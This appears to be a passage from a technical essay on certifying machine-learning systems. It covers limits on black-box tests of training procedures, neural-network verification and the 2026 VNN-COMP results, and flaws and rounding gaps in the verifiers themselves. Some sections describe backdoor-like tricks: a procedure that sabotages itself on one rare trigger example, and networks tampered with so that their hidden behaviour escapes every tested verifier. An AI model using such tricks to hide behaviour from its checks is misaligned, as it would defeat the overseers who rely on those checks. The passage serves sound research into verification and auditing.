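The theorem concerns black-box tests for EvaluateAlg, the problem of using N data points to decide whether a training procedure A has risk below a threshold τ when trained on n points. The tester may run A any finite number of times, on subsets of the data, altered data or invented data, and may choose each run based on the results of earlier ones. The tester may examine the resulting models in any way, but may not look inside A. The test then passes or fails A. It must be valid, meaning that its probability of passing a procedure whose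 risk is τ or more is at most α, for any procedure and any data source. Its power is the probability that it passes a procedure whose risk is below τ.

If the loss has no upper limit, the power is never more than α, so the test does no better than a lottery that passes procedures at random. If the loss is bounded and the number of possible data points is infinite, then

power ≤ α × (1 + (τ′ − R(A)) / (Rmax − τ′))^(N/n).

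Here Rmax is the highest risk any model could have, and τ′ = τ(1 + (1/α − 1)/N), which is nearly equal to τ when N is large. For a perfect procedure (R(A) = 0) with Rmax = 1, the limit is about α/(1 − τ)^(N/n). With α = 5%, the limit takes the following values.

| Threshold τ | Highest power if N = n | Highest power if N = 10n | N/n needed before the limit reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 100% | 4.3 |
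| 10% | 5.6% | 14% | 28 |
| 2% | 5.1% | 6.1% | 148 |

Even if the procedure never makes a mistake, a tester with ten times as much data as one training run needs has at most a 6.1% chance of confirming that its risk is below 2%. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the theorem holds for any number of training runs. A developer who trains on nearly all the available data has barely more data than one run needs.

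In the proof, A is the perfect procedure, and B is a copy that behaves identically unless the training set contains one particular example, in which case B returns a model that is always wrong. Because there are infinitely many possible examples, the proof can use one that the tester will almost certainly never invent. Suppose this example is just common enough in the world to turn up in 2% of training sets of size n. B then has a risk of about 2%, so a valid test may pass it at most 5% of the time. But if N = n, the tester's data lack the example 98% of the time, and every run of B is then indistinguishable from a run of A. The test therefore cannot pass A more than about 0.05/0.98 = 5.1% of the time. If N = 10n, the data lack the example with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, which gives the 6.1% in the table.

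A simple test comes close to this limit. It divides the data into batches of n + 1 points, trains a model on n points from each batch, and tries the model on the remaining point. To confirm a risk below 2%, it needs 149 batches without a failure. Reusing the data more cleverly can hardly improve on this.

Testing a single trained model avoids the problem because its training set is already fixed. If that set contained the saboteur's example, the model is wrong about everything and fails on the first new case. Otherwise the model is fine, and it no longer matters what other training sets would have produced. After 149 new cases without a failure, the tester can reject a failure rate of 2% or more at the same 5% level. Testing the procedure this way requires a new training set for each of the 149 observations.

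Luo and Barber show that it rarely helps to assume the procedure is stable, meaning that leaving out one training example hardly changes the result. The assumption is natural because a procedure that one example can ruin seems far-fetched. But with a million training examples, the limit on power stays exactly the same even if we assume that leaving out any one of them changes whether the model is right on at most two new cases in a million, on average. If the effect is far smaller than that, the procedure's models all have nearly the same risk, so testing one of them also evaluates the procedure. No level of stability between these two is useful. Stability is also hard to check, because Kim and Barber had earlier proved a similar limit on black-box tests for it. Similar limits apply to tests of which of two procedures is better.

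Cross-validation, the most common way of reusing data, has the same limitation. It divides the data into K parts, trains K models, each with a different part left out, tests each model on the part it has not seen, and averages the results. The developer need not deploy any of these K models. For ordinary linear regression, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023) proved that the average estimates the error of models trained on other samples from the same population, rather than the error of the model in hand. It is therefore an estimate of R(A), and often a reasonable one. But all K models come from the same N data points, so cross-validation cannot reveal the saboteur's example if it is missing from those points.

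### What guarantees about training can still offer

The limit on black-box tests does not apply to someone who can look inside the procedure. Luo and Barber give the example of nearest-neighbour prediction, which predicts the outcome of a new case by averaging the outcomes of the most similar training cases. Its risk is fairly easy to estimate even when the source of the data is unknown, and mathematicians have proved that it is stable. The saboteur's trick fails because anyone can see that the method contains no hidden trigger. Modern training procedures may be too complicated to analyse this way with current mathematics, but later work could change that.

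A successful analysis of a training procedure would also cover models not yet trained, as Certigrad's theorem does in its narrow field. Selsam, Liang and Dill proved the theorem once, and it applies to every network that meets its conditions, with no overhead when the system runs.

Unlike a test result, theory can also explain why a property holds. Qiu and colleagues found that, at the same loss, larger models have shorter descriptions than smaller ones, which helps explain why they do well on new text despite having more weights. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, their bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, so it predicted gradual overfitting, in which a model starts to memorise its examples. Lamb and colleagues found that the strength of the guarantee depended more on the size of the adaptation than on the size of the judge. A developer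 can use findings like these to decide how to train the next model, for instance by keeping changes small so that the result is easier to certify.

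## What can be proved about one trained network?

After training, a network is a fixed calculation built from multiplications, additions and a few simple functions. A proof about it need not depend on how training produced the weights, just as translation validation compares a compiler's output with its input without examining the steps between them. Network verification covers every input in a stated region, which usually contains far more inputs than anyone could test.

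The claim again has the form "if P(x) then Q(f(x))", so a verifier searches for an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. If it proves that no such input exists, the claim is proved. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. Otherwise the claim remains undecided, because the verifier ran out of time or memory or because its method was too imprecise.

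### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks that verifiers handle use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons (the network's basic units) and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The claim that y is at most 1.5 is true because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. In a network with thousands of neurons, nobody could see such a bound by inspection, so a verifier has to prove it mechanically.

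The simplest method, interval bounds, records the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The claim is that the sum is at most 1.5, which this bound neither proves nor refutes. The bound is loose because it adds the two ReLUs' maximums, which never occur together. ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1, where ReLU(−x) is 0.

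Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x in the formulas. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels and the total is 1, which is below 1.5, so the claim is proved.

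Splitting the region at x = 0 also works. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so even interval bounds give y ≤ 1. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) equals −x, which gives the same bound. The two halves cover the region, so this proves the claim.

If the claim had been that y is at most 0.9, no method could have proved it, because it is false at x = 1. A verifier would instead need to find that or another counterexample.

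### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Verifiers for larger networks combine the same techniques. Bound propagation works layer by layer, using the bounds on one layer's output to determine l and u for the next, so looseness tends to build up with depth. The gap between ReLU and the straight line above it is widest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 if z ranges from −1 to 1 but only 0.05 if z ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, so claims about small input regions are much easier to prove.

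When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem and tries again on each part, a method called branch-and-bound. It can cut the input region into pieces, or treat positive and negative values of one neuron's z separately. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so its gap disappears. The verifier drops every part for which the bounds now suffice and splits the others further. Once it has split every ReLU whose sign was uncertain, only linear problems remain, which it can solve exactly. Branch-and-bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given exact arithmetic and enough time.

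That time can be very long, because k neurons of uncertain sign give up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Much research goes into finding tighter bounds, which let the verifier drop more parts early. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, note that bounding each neuron on its own has an inherent limit, whichever lines one chooses. Bounds that link several neurons are tighter but take longer to compute, so Shmuel and Katz computed them only for a few neurons, chosen by the rules that verifiers already use to decide where to split. With this addition, the verifier Marabou settled 49% more claims about networks that read handwritten digits, and its running time fell by 17%.

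### What NP-completeness implies

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU. A problem is in NP if its solutions can be checked quickly. Here a solution is a counterexample, and checking it takes one run of the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, since a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

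A set of test problems called SAT ReLU shows how verifying a network can be difficult even when it has no more than 700 hidden neurons. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how Edoardo Manino built the set from logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables. The puzzle is to find values that make a formula true. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. Half of the network computes the formula, and the other half detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes the formula true without triggering the detector solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every such network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

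Unless P = NP, no complete verifier can be fast on every ReLU network. A particular network may still be easy to verify, and a larger network is not necessarily harder. An incomplete verifier can be fast on every network if it is allowed to leave claims undecided. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify.

### Rules for avoiding collisions

The field's oldest standard problem, ACAS Xu, comes from a system that helps aircraft avoid each other. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five measurements of the distance, angles and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder. It then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

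The engineers who designed the software could write down rules for it because every input is a physical quantity whose meaning they knew. In one example from *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. P becomes a range for each of the five measurements, and Q requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. A proof of the rule covers every combination of values in those ranges and does not depend on recorded examples.

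The competition uses ten such properties. It checks four of them on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, which makes 186 problems. When researchers first attempted them, the verifier took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition allows 116 seconds per problem.

Even so, the rules describe only part of what the system should do. A useless network that advised a strong left turn in every situation would still satisfy the rule about the intruder ahead.

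### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Its regular track had 3,373 instances, each with a network, a claim and a time limit. Tools gained ten points for each correct verdict and lost 150 for each wrong one, and the organisers then rescaled the points to give each set of instances equal weight. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 points. It decided 3,164 instances, or 94%, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and decided 3,108 instances. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

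SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, indicates how much the advanced methods add. It searches for counterexamples by repeatedly nudging an input towards a violation. If that fails, it attempts a proof using linear bounds without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. Linear bounds alone therefore prove far less than the advanced methods on these problems, although part of the gap comes from other techniques and from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

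The 94% covers only problems selected for the competition, not all the claims people would like to prove. Proposers choose problems with current tools in mind, and the competing teams vote on which ones enter the regular track. Nearly a third of the instances concern two tiny networks that classify sentences. The following selection, with figures from Ladner and colleagues, illustrates the range.

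| Benchmark | What the networks do | Weights | Inputs | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT | Classify small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Compute randomly generated functions | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 |
| cGAN | Generate road images and estimate distances | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 |
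| VGGNet-16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary. If the input region were a single point, verifying a network of any size would amount to running it once. A region with two inputs is still manageable, because a verifier could divide each input's range into a thousand steps and compute bounds for the resulting million squares. For an image with 3,072 inputs, halving the range of each input once would produce about 10⁹²⁵ pieces. The largest TLL networks have 67 million weights, many of them zero, but only two inputs. In some of the VGGNet-16 instances, only one pixel of the photograph is allowed to change.

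Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its neurons have an uncertain sign, without changing any of its outputs. The rewrite makes a claim about the network harder to prove or disprove, but doesn't change whether the claim is true.

Size still matters in practice because the verifier has to store the network and its bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the usual programs keep both on one graphics processor. They adapted methods used to train large models to spread the data over several processors. This relieves the memory shortage but does not tighten the bounds.

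### What has been proved about transformers

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks of similar size because straight lines fit the operations in their attention layers less well than they fit ReLU. These layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. They also use softmax, which turns scores into proportions by exponentiating them and dividing by the total.

Many verifiers for transformers use zonotopes, which describe every quantity as a fixed centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the small network above, the input is an unknown b, and the two ReLU outputs lie within 0.25 + 0.5b + 0.25c and 0.25 − 0.5b + 0.25d, where c and d are new unknowns. Their sum is 0.5 + 0.25c + 0.25d. The b terms cancel, as x did before, so the sum is at most 1. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes the general procedure in its appendix. The verifier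 encloses the input region in a zonotope, passes it through each layer so that the result still contains every possible value, and checks that the final zonotope contains no unsafe outputs.

Zonotopes approximate softmax poorly. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) extends them with constraints and on-off variables to fit softmax more closely. The standard way to compute bounds from these richer sets takes exponential time, and the paper addresses this problem. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds with adjustable settings. This method verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and its bounds improved most on the older ones in deeper networks.

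The transformers in these studies are small. The two in the competition's ViT benchmark have two and three layers and correctly classify about 60% of the images in a standard test set. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to analyse. The claim for each image is that changing its colour values by up to 1/255 each does not alter the answer.

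Work on language models has reached GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 124 million weights in its smallest version. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's words inside the model. For 40% of 50 texts, it certified that no change within a radius of 0.002 would alter GPT-2's choice of next token from a vocabulary of 50,257. The method relies on a safety multiplier found by trial, so its bound is not a proof in the strict sense. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 lowered the success rate from 54% to 40% but eliminated the false certificates, and none appeared in 450 trials on GPT-2 and a smaller model.

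Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained bounds for individual layers of GPT-2 and other small open models while checking how well simpler, interpretable networks imitate them. They wrote that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so for each layer they enclosed the values that a set of altered sentences produced there in a separate region, rather than carrying one region of inputs through the whole network. Even taken together, the layer bounds therefore do not guarantee anything about what the model will write.

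In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT in a paper subtitled "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a way of representing sets of values, such as intervals or zonotopes. The word "towards" suggests that verifying large models is still a goal. Ladner and colleagues cite the paper among the work behind the verifier NeuralSAT.

Another approach replaces the transformer with something simpler. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps running totals, can compute a language model's attention mechanism exactly. It then approximates that network by a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that assigns a number to each text. A test on samples of the model's output checks, with a chosen level of confidence, whether the automaton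 is close enough. The formal guarantees hold only for a restricted type of transformer. They are also statistical, because the test relies on samples, so rare outputs could still differ.

These methods are therefore still far from certifying frontier language models. Qwen3-235B, one of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned, has about 1,900 times as many weights as GPT-2. The narrow scope of the certificates is a bigger obstacle than model size. Each GPT-2 certificate concerns one token after one text, while a reply may run to hundreds of tokens, each dependent on those before it. A developer also cannot cover all prompts by verifying a small region around each, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

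### The missing specification

Even an unlimited verifier would need a claim to prove. Most proofs about image classifiers concern robustness, which requires that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. For a chosen input x₀ and small numbers ε and δ, this means

for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖ ‖ measures the size of a difference. For a classifier, the requirement is usually that the answer stays the same.

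Robustness is popular because researchers can state it without describing what is in the picture. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "a photograph of a stop sign" or of the inputs a network will receive in use. Researchers therefore define small regions around examples they already have, and a new photograph almost never falls inside one of them. Robustness also doesn't require the answer to be right, so a network that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly robust.

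Sometimes the claim itself is wrong, because a small change can turn one handwritten digit into a passable version of another, and the network should then change its answer. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. They collected counterexamples from α,β-CROWN and accepted a network's new answer if at least about 30% of a panel of other networks agreed with it. They then examined the pictures for one digit network and one network for small colour photographs. By their counts, 79 of the 695 digit counterexamples (11%) and 35 of the 615 photograph counterexamples (6%) were not real errors.

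They also tried a more lenient claim, which allows any label the panel considers reasonable for the original image. This raised the number of images with a proof from 402 to 431 for one digit network. But the improvement depends on the panel's judgement, and the manual check showed that the panel was often wrong about which counterexamples were real. Of the 48 digit counterexamples it had excused, 13 were genuine mistakes.

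For text, even a "small change" is hard to define. The safeNLP benchmark, which builds on *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), covers two kinds of sentence that matter for safety: questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to classify the sentence as inside or outside the class of interest. To state a claim, the designers take a sentence from that class and produce variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing. They convert all the variants into numbers and draw the smallest box that contains them. The verifier must then prove that the network assigns every point in the box to the same class as the original sentence.

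The box only approximates the set of sentences with the same meaning. It can leave out paraphrases that nobody generated, and it can include points that correspond to no sentence or to one with a different meaning. In 30 dimensions, a cube's corners are about 5.5 times as far from its centre as the middles of its faces, which leaves plenty of room for such points. The proof also covers only the small network. If the language model converts a new paraphrase into numbers outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to that paraphrase. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls this separation between real objects and the numbers that represent them the embedding gap.

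Honesty and harmlessness are harder still to specify. A language model takes in tokens and produces scores for the next token, so P and Q would have to be conditions on those tokens and scores. Whether an answer is honest depends on what the model has grounds to believe, and whether it is harmful can depend on who reads it and why. Developers also have nothing like a compiler's source program to use as the specification, because they train networks when they have examples of what they want but no general procedure for computing it.

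One could use a second network to judge the first network's answers, then prove that the first never produces an answer the second would reject. This would prove only that the two networks agree, and the second might be wrong.

### Proving part of what matters

Proofs of narrower properties are still useful. A proof that a collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is approaching head-on rules out a deadly error, even though it doesn't show that the network's other advice is good. Engineers have found many such rules for networks whose inputs have a known meaning. For example, if a network estimates how long an aircraft part will last, its estimate must not move in the wrong direction when the sensor readings shift. For networks that control simple machines, a rule can cover every state within set limits, because the state consists of only two to six numbers.

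*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from other fields. A network that approves loans should make the same decision when only a protected attribute of the applicant changes. An audit can test this on past applicants, while a proof can cover a continuous range of possible applicants. In malware detection, P can describe the changes an attacker can make without breaking the malicious program, such as appending harmless bytes. These claims also leave gaps. A lender's network could pass the fairness check and still discriminate through postcodes if the claim mentions only the protected attribute.

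Engineers can enforce some rules with ordinary code instead of proving that the network follows them. A few lines could block "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder is approaching head-on and choose the advice with the next lowest score. This is often a sensible precaution, and it works whether or not the network is verified. It helps less with robustness, because a program that receives an altered image has no access to the original. Trying to prove a rule can also reveal violations before deployment, when developers can still change the network.

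A network has something like a source program when it is a compressed version of another network. Developers often compress a trained model by rounding its weights, and they want the smaller version to behave like the original, so the original serves as the specification. Any faults in the original carry over. Until 2026 the standard language for verification problems could refer to only one network at a time, but its new version can compare several. Tumlin and colleagues treated the rounded weights as unknown within a narrow range. For a digit classifier, they let one layer's weights vary by as much as rounding to 8 bits could change them. They proved that the classification would remain safe for 69 of 100 test images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The bounds were too loose to decide the other 31.

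## Can the verification tools themselves be trusted?

A network verifier is a program, and a bug in it can make it report a false claim as proved. Someone who relies on a verifier instead of a guarantee about training has to trust the verifier rather than the training software. Modern verifiers are complicated. α,β-CROWN, the 2026 competition winner, combines several ways of computing bounds and splitting problems, runs much of the work on graphics processors, and uses a commercial solver on some problems.

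A verifier requires more trust when it reports that no counterexample exists than when it finds one. Running the network is enough to confirm a counterexample, but no comparable test can confirm that none exists.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Under the competition's rules, if one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample to the same claim, the second tool must supply the input it found. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the input violates the claim, the first tool was wrong. The organisers count a reported proof as correct if nobody refutes it.

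Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the stated conditions slightly, because computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could therefore both be right, since one tool could prove the original claim while another found an input just outside the region the claim covered. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the region. If the output falls short of violating the claim by 0.0001 or less, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers don't penalise a tool that reported a proof.

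The organisers count incorrect results together with missing counterexamples. The totals for the regular track were as follows.

| Tool | Final place | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Proofs credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 13 | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 94 | 1,639 |
| nnenum | 11 | 58 | 683 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 14 | 544 |
| ACT | 10 | 10 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 2 | 204 |
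| CORA | 6 | 1 | 878 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1,982 |

The other five tools, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v, had none.

A high count does not necessarily mean that a tool reported many false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The results for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks, fit this explanation. The leading tools found counterexamples to 47 of the 186 claims, while Agate had 46 penalties and no accepted counterexamples. Agate probably recognised most of the violations but reported the wrong inputs. Such a mistake is fairly harmless because running the network on the reported input exposes it.

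The final ranking is also a poor guide to reliability. A tool's score on a set of problems cannot fall below zero, so errors concentrated in a few sets have little effect on its total score. NeuralSAT came fourth despite its 94 errors.

A low error count does not show that a tool is sound either. SobolBox tries many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a claim holds if it finds no violation, which is not a proof. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". It still received credit for 204 proofs and had only two errors. On the cGAN problems, which concern generated road images, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. The competition's winner had therefore not proved at least one of those nine claims, which counted as correct because nobody had refuted it.

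### Problems with known answers

Testers can catch a false proof that no other tool refutes only if they know the right answer in advance. They do for the SAT ReLU problems, which encode logical puzzles as networks. Edoardo Manino generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so he knew the right answer to each before any verifier ran.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench to catch verifiers that report false proofs. Its designers plant counterexamples that the usual search methods, such as SuperSimple's, have difficulty finding. If a verifier reports a proof for one of these problems, the designers can disprove it by producing the hidden input. The 2026 version has 60 problems on two networks.

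Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, do the opposite and build problems for which the claim is certainly true. One of their methods uses pairs of neurons that receive the same number s but add different constants to it, such as 0.1 and 0. The difference

ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s)

is never negative, because ReLU never decreases. But if s ranges from −1 to 1 and a verifier bounds the two neurons separately, it can only conclude that the difference is at least −1. With many such pairs, these errors add up, while the true answer stays the same. Another method works out exactly how far an input can move before the network's answer changes, then sets the claim just inside that distance. This leaves little room for rounding errors. However, the distance comes from an optimisation solver, so here the "known" answer partly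 depends on another piece of software.

Testing a verifier on true claims cannot expose false proofs, but it can reveal false alarms and show why the verifier gets stuck. Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers and found several problems with numerical tolerances and an implementation bug.

A developer can also look for errors without knowing the correct answer. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the neurons' values with the bounds it computed. If the bounds put a neuron between 0 and 1 and an actual run gives 1.2, the bounds are wrong. This check catches some bugs but can miss an error that affects only a few inputs. ACT still had ten results on the competition's error list.

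### Exact arithmetic and rounding

A bug-free verifier can still certify the wrong thing. Most verifiers treat the network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls this the implementation gap, which resembles the gap between source code and a compiled program.

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the effect is the same. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, it can also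 change from one run to the next.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(1+|x|), always increases with x. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but x = 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994, which is smaller. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, but the deployed function would violate that claim.

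*No Soundness in the Real World* reported in June 2025 that none of the eight verifiers it tested was sound for the deployed network. The tests used digit classifiers deliberately altered so that their behaviour depended on numerical details of the computer running them. A network could classify nearly all digits correctly on one setup and nearly all wrongly on another. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. The paper also proves that the standard methods of computing bounds can fail in this way even when they allow for rounding in their own calculations, because they still aim to bound the mathematically exact output.

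This result shows what an attacker could hide, but not how often ordinary networks go wrong. Rounding usually changes an untampered network's output very little, so it matters mainly when the network is close to changing its answer. But someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier cannot assume it is untampered.

The verifier's bounds cover the deployed network's real output if the network always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order, precision and rounding. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not ensure this unless the deployed network used it too. Fixing these details limits the certificate to that setup, and the developer may have to give up faster hardware whose order of operations varies.

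Another option is to verify the network's actual code with tools made for ordinary software, which already model rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single functions like SoftSign to complete networks with up to 170,000 weights. They knew the right answers, either from how they had built the problems or from checking every possible input. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong.

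For now, the tools that analyse the right object, the network's code, seldom reach a verdict. This is partly because C doesn't fully specify functions such as tanh, so different libraries can return slightly different values. Manino and colleagues gave the tools explicit code for these functions, but the results hardly improved. Most of the tools had improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out, so some of the remaining weakness may be because developers have paid little attention to neural networks.

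### Proofs that a small program can check

Pnueli and colleagues' division of labour for compilers, in which a complicated analyser finds a proof and a simple checker confirms it, also works for network verifiers. It relies on a fact about linear inequalities called Farkas' lemma. Write a set of inequalities as Az ≤ b, where z is the list of unknowns. The inequalities have no common solution exactly when there is a list w of non-negative multipliers such that

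wᵀA = 0 and wᵀb < 0.

Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier in w and adding the results cancels every unknown and leaves an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −0.5. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

The small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, again serves as an example. The claim is that y is at most 1.5, so any counterexample would need y to be at least 1.5. The proof splits the problem at x = 0:

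- If x is at least 0, then y = x. A counterexample would have to satisfy x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −1.5. With both multipliers equal to 1, the sum is 0 ≤ −0.5.
- If x is at most 0, then y = −x. A counterexample would have to satisfy −x ≤ 1 and x ≤ −1.5, which again add up to 0 ≤ −0.5.

The verifier Marabou can produce proofs of this kind for larger networks. It records its branch-and-bound search as a tree and stores, at the end of each branch, multipliers showing that the remaining linear inequalities have no solution. At each branching point, the checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility. At the end of each branch, it multiplies the inequalities by the stored multipliers, adds them, and confirms that the result is impossible. It must also confirm the tighter bounds that Marabou derives during the search. If any step fails, the checker rejects the whole proof.

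A checker written as ordinary code could have its own bugs and rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote one in Imandra, a programming language combined with a proof assistant, and proved it sound, meaning that if it accepts a proof, no counterexample exists. Their checker is the counterpart of a verified compiler validator. They also hope people who work with proof assistants will be able to use network verifiers as they already use other automatic solvers.

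The proof grows with the tree, since every branch needs its own multipliers. If a verifier settles a claim by splitting it into a million cases, it has to store a million sets of multipliers, and the checker has to go through them all. Producing proofs is an active area of research. Duong and Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, have worked with Dwyer on generating and checking them. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

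One can also prove the verifier itself correct, as CompCert's developers did with their compiler. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one component of the verifier VeRAPAk. The drawback is that a change to the code may require a new proof, as Pnueli and colleagues saw with verified compilers.

### A verifier written by a coding agent

Vibecheck, the runner-up, is a good test of how much these proofs would add. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, had the coding agent write it, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes and several other techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. They describe the solver as "maybe new".

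Readers don't have to trust this code to accept the 1,161 counterexamples it found, because the organisers ran the networks on them. But to accept its 1,947 reported proofs, they have to trust every part of the program that can affect a verdict, as well as Gurobi, the commercial solver it uses.

The competition does provide some evidence that the tools can be trusted. Vibecheck entered every set of problems, including SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, and had no recorded errors. α,β-CROWN found more than a thousand counterexamples, so Vibecheck had many chances to report a proof that another tool could refute. But most were easy to find, since even SuperSimple found nearly as many. A false proof is more likely to go unnoticed where counterexamples are rare and no tool finds one. Vibecheck's agreement with α,β-CROWN is also weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated programs, because the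 two tighten their bounds in similar ways and could share a flaw.

If Vibecheck produced checkable proofs, nobody would have to trust its code or the coding agent. A bug could slow the tool down or cause the checker to reject its proofs, but it could not make a sound checker accept a false claim. The agent could even rewrite the whole verifier without anyone having to review the new code.

The trusted base would then consist of the checker, the proof assistant used to verify it, and whatever translates the network and the claim into inequalities. Translation can introduce errors, since a tool that misreads a claim can give a valid proof of a different one. The first version of the competition's language for claims had no standard program for reading it, so each team wrote its own, and these programs differed subtly in what they accepted. The second version, released in 2026, has a formal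 grammar and ready-made programs for reading it. The checker would still have to account for rounding in the deployed network, since a proof in exact arithmetic does not cover it.

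## What can be learned by examining a model's internals?

Nobody has a formal specification of honesty or of the absence of hidden goals, so a verifier cannot prove either. Developers can instead look for evidence about these properties with an interpretability audit, which examines a model's internals as well as its answers. An audit can find problems that nobody thought to specify, but it cannot prove that a model has no problems.

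### What auditors work with

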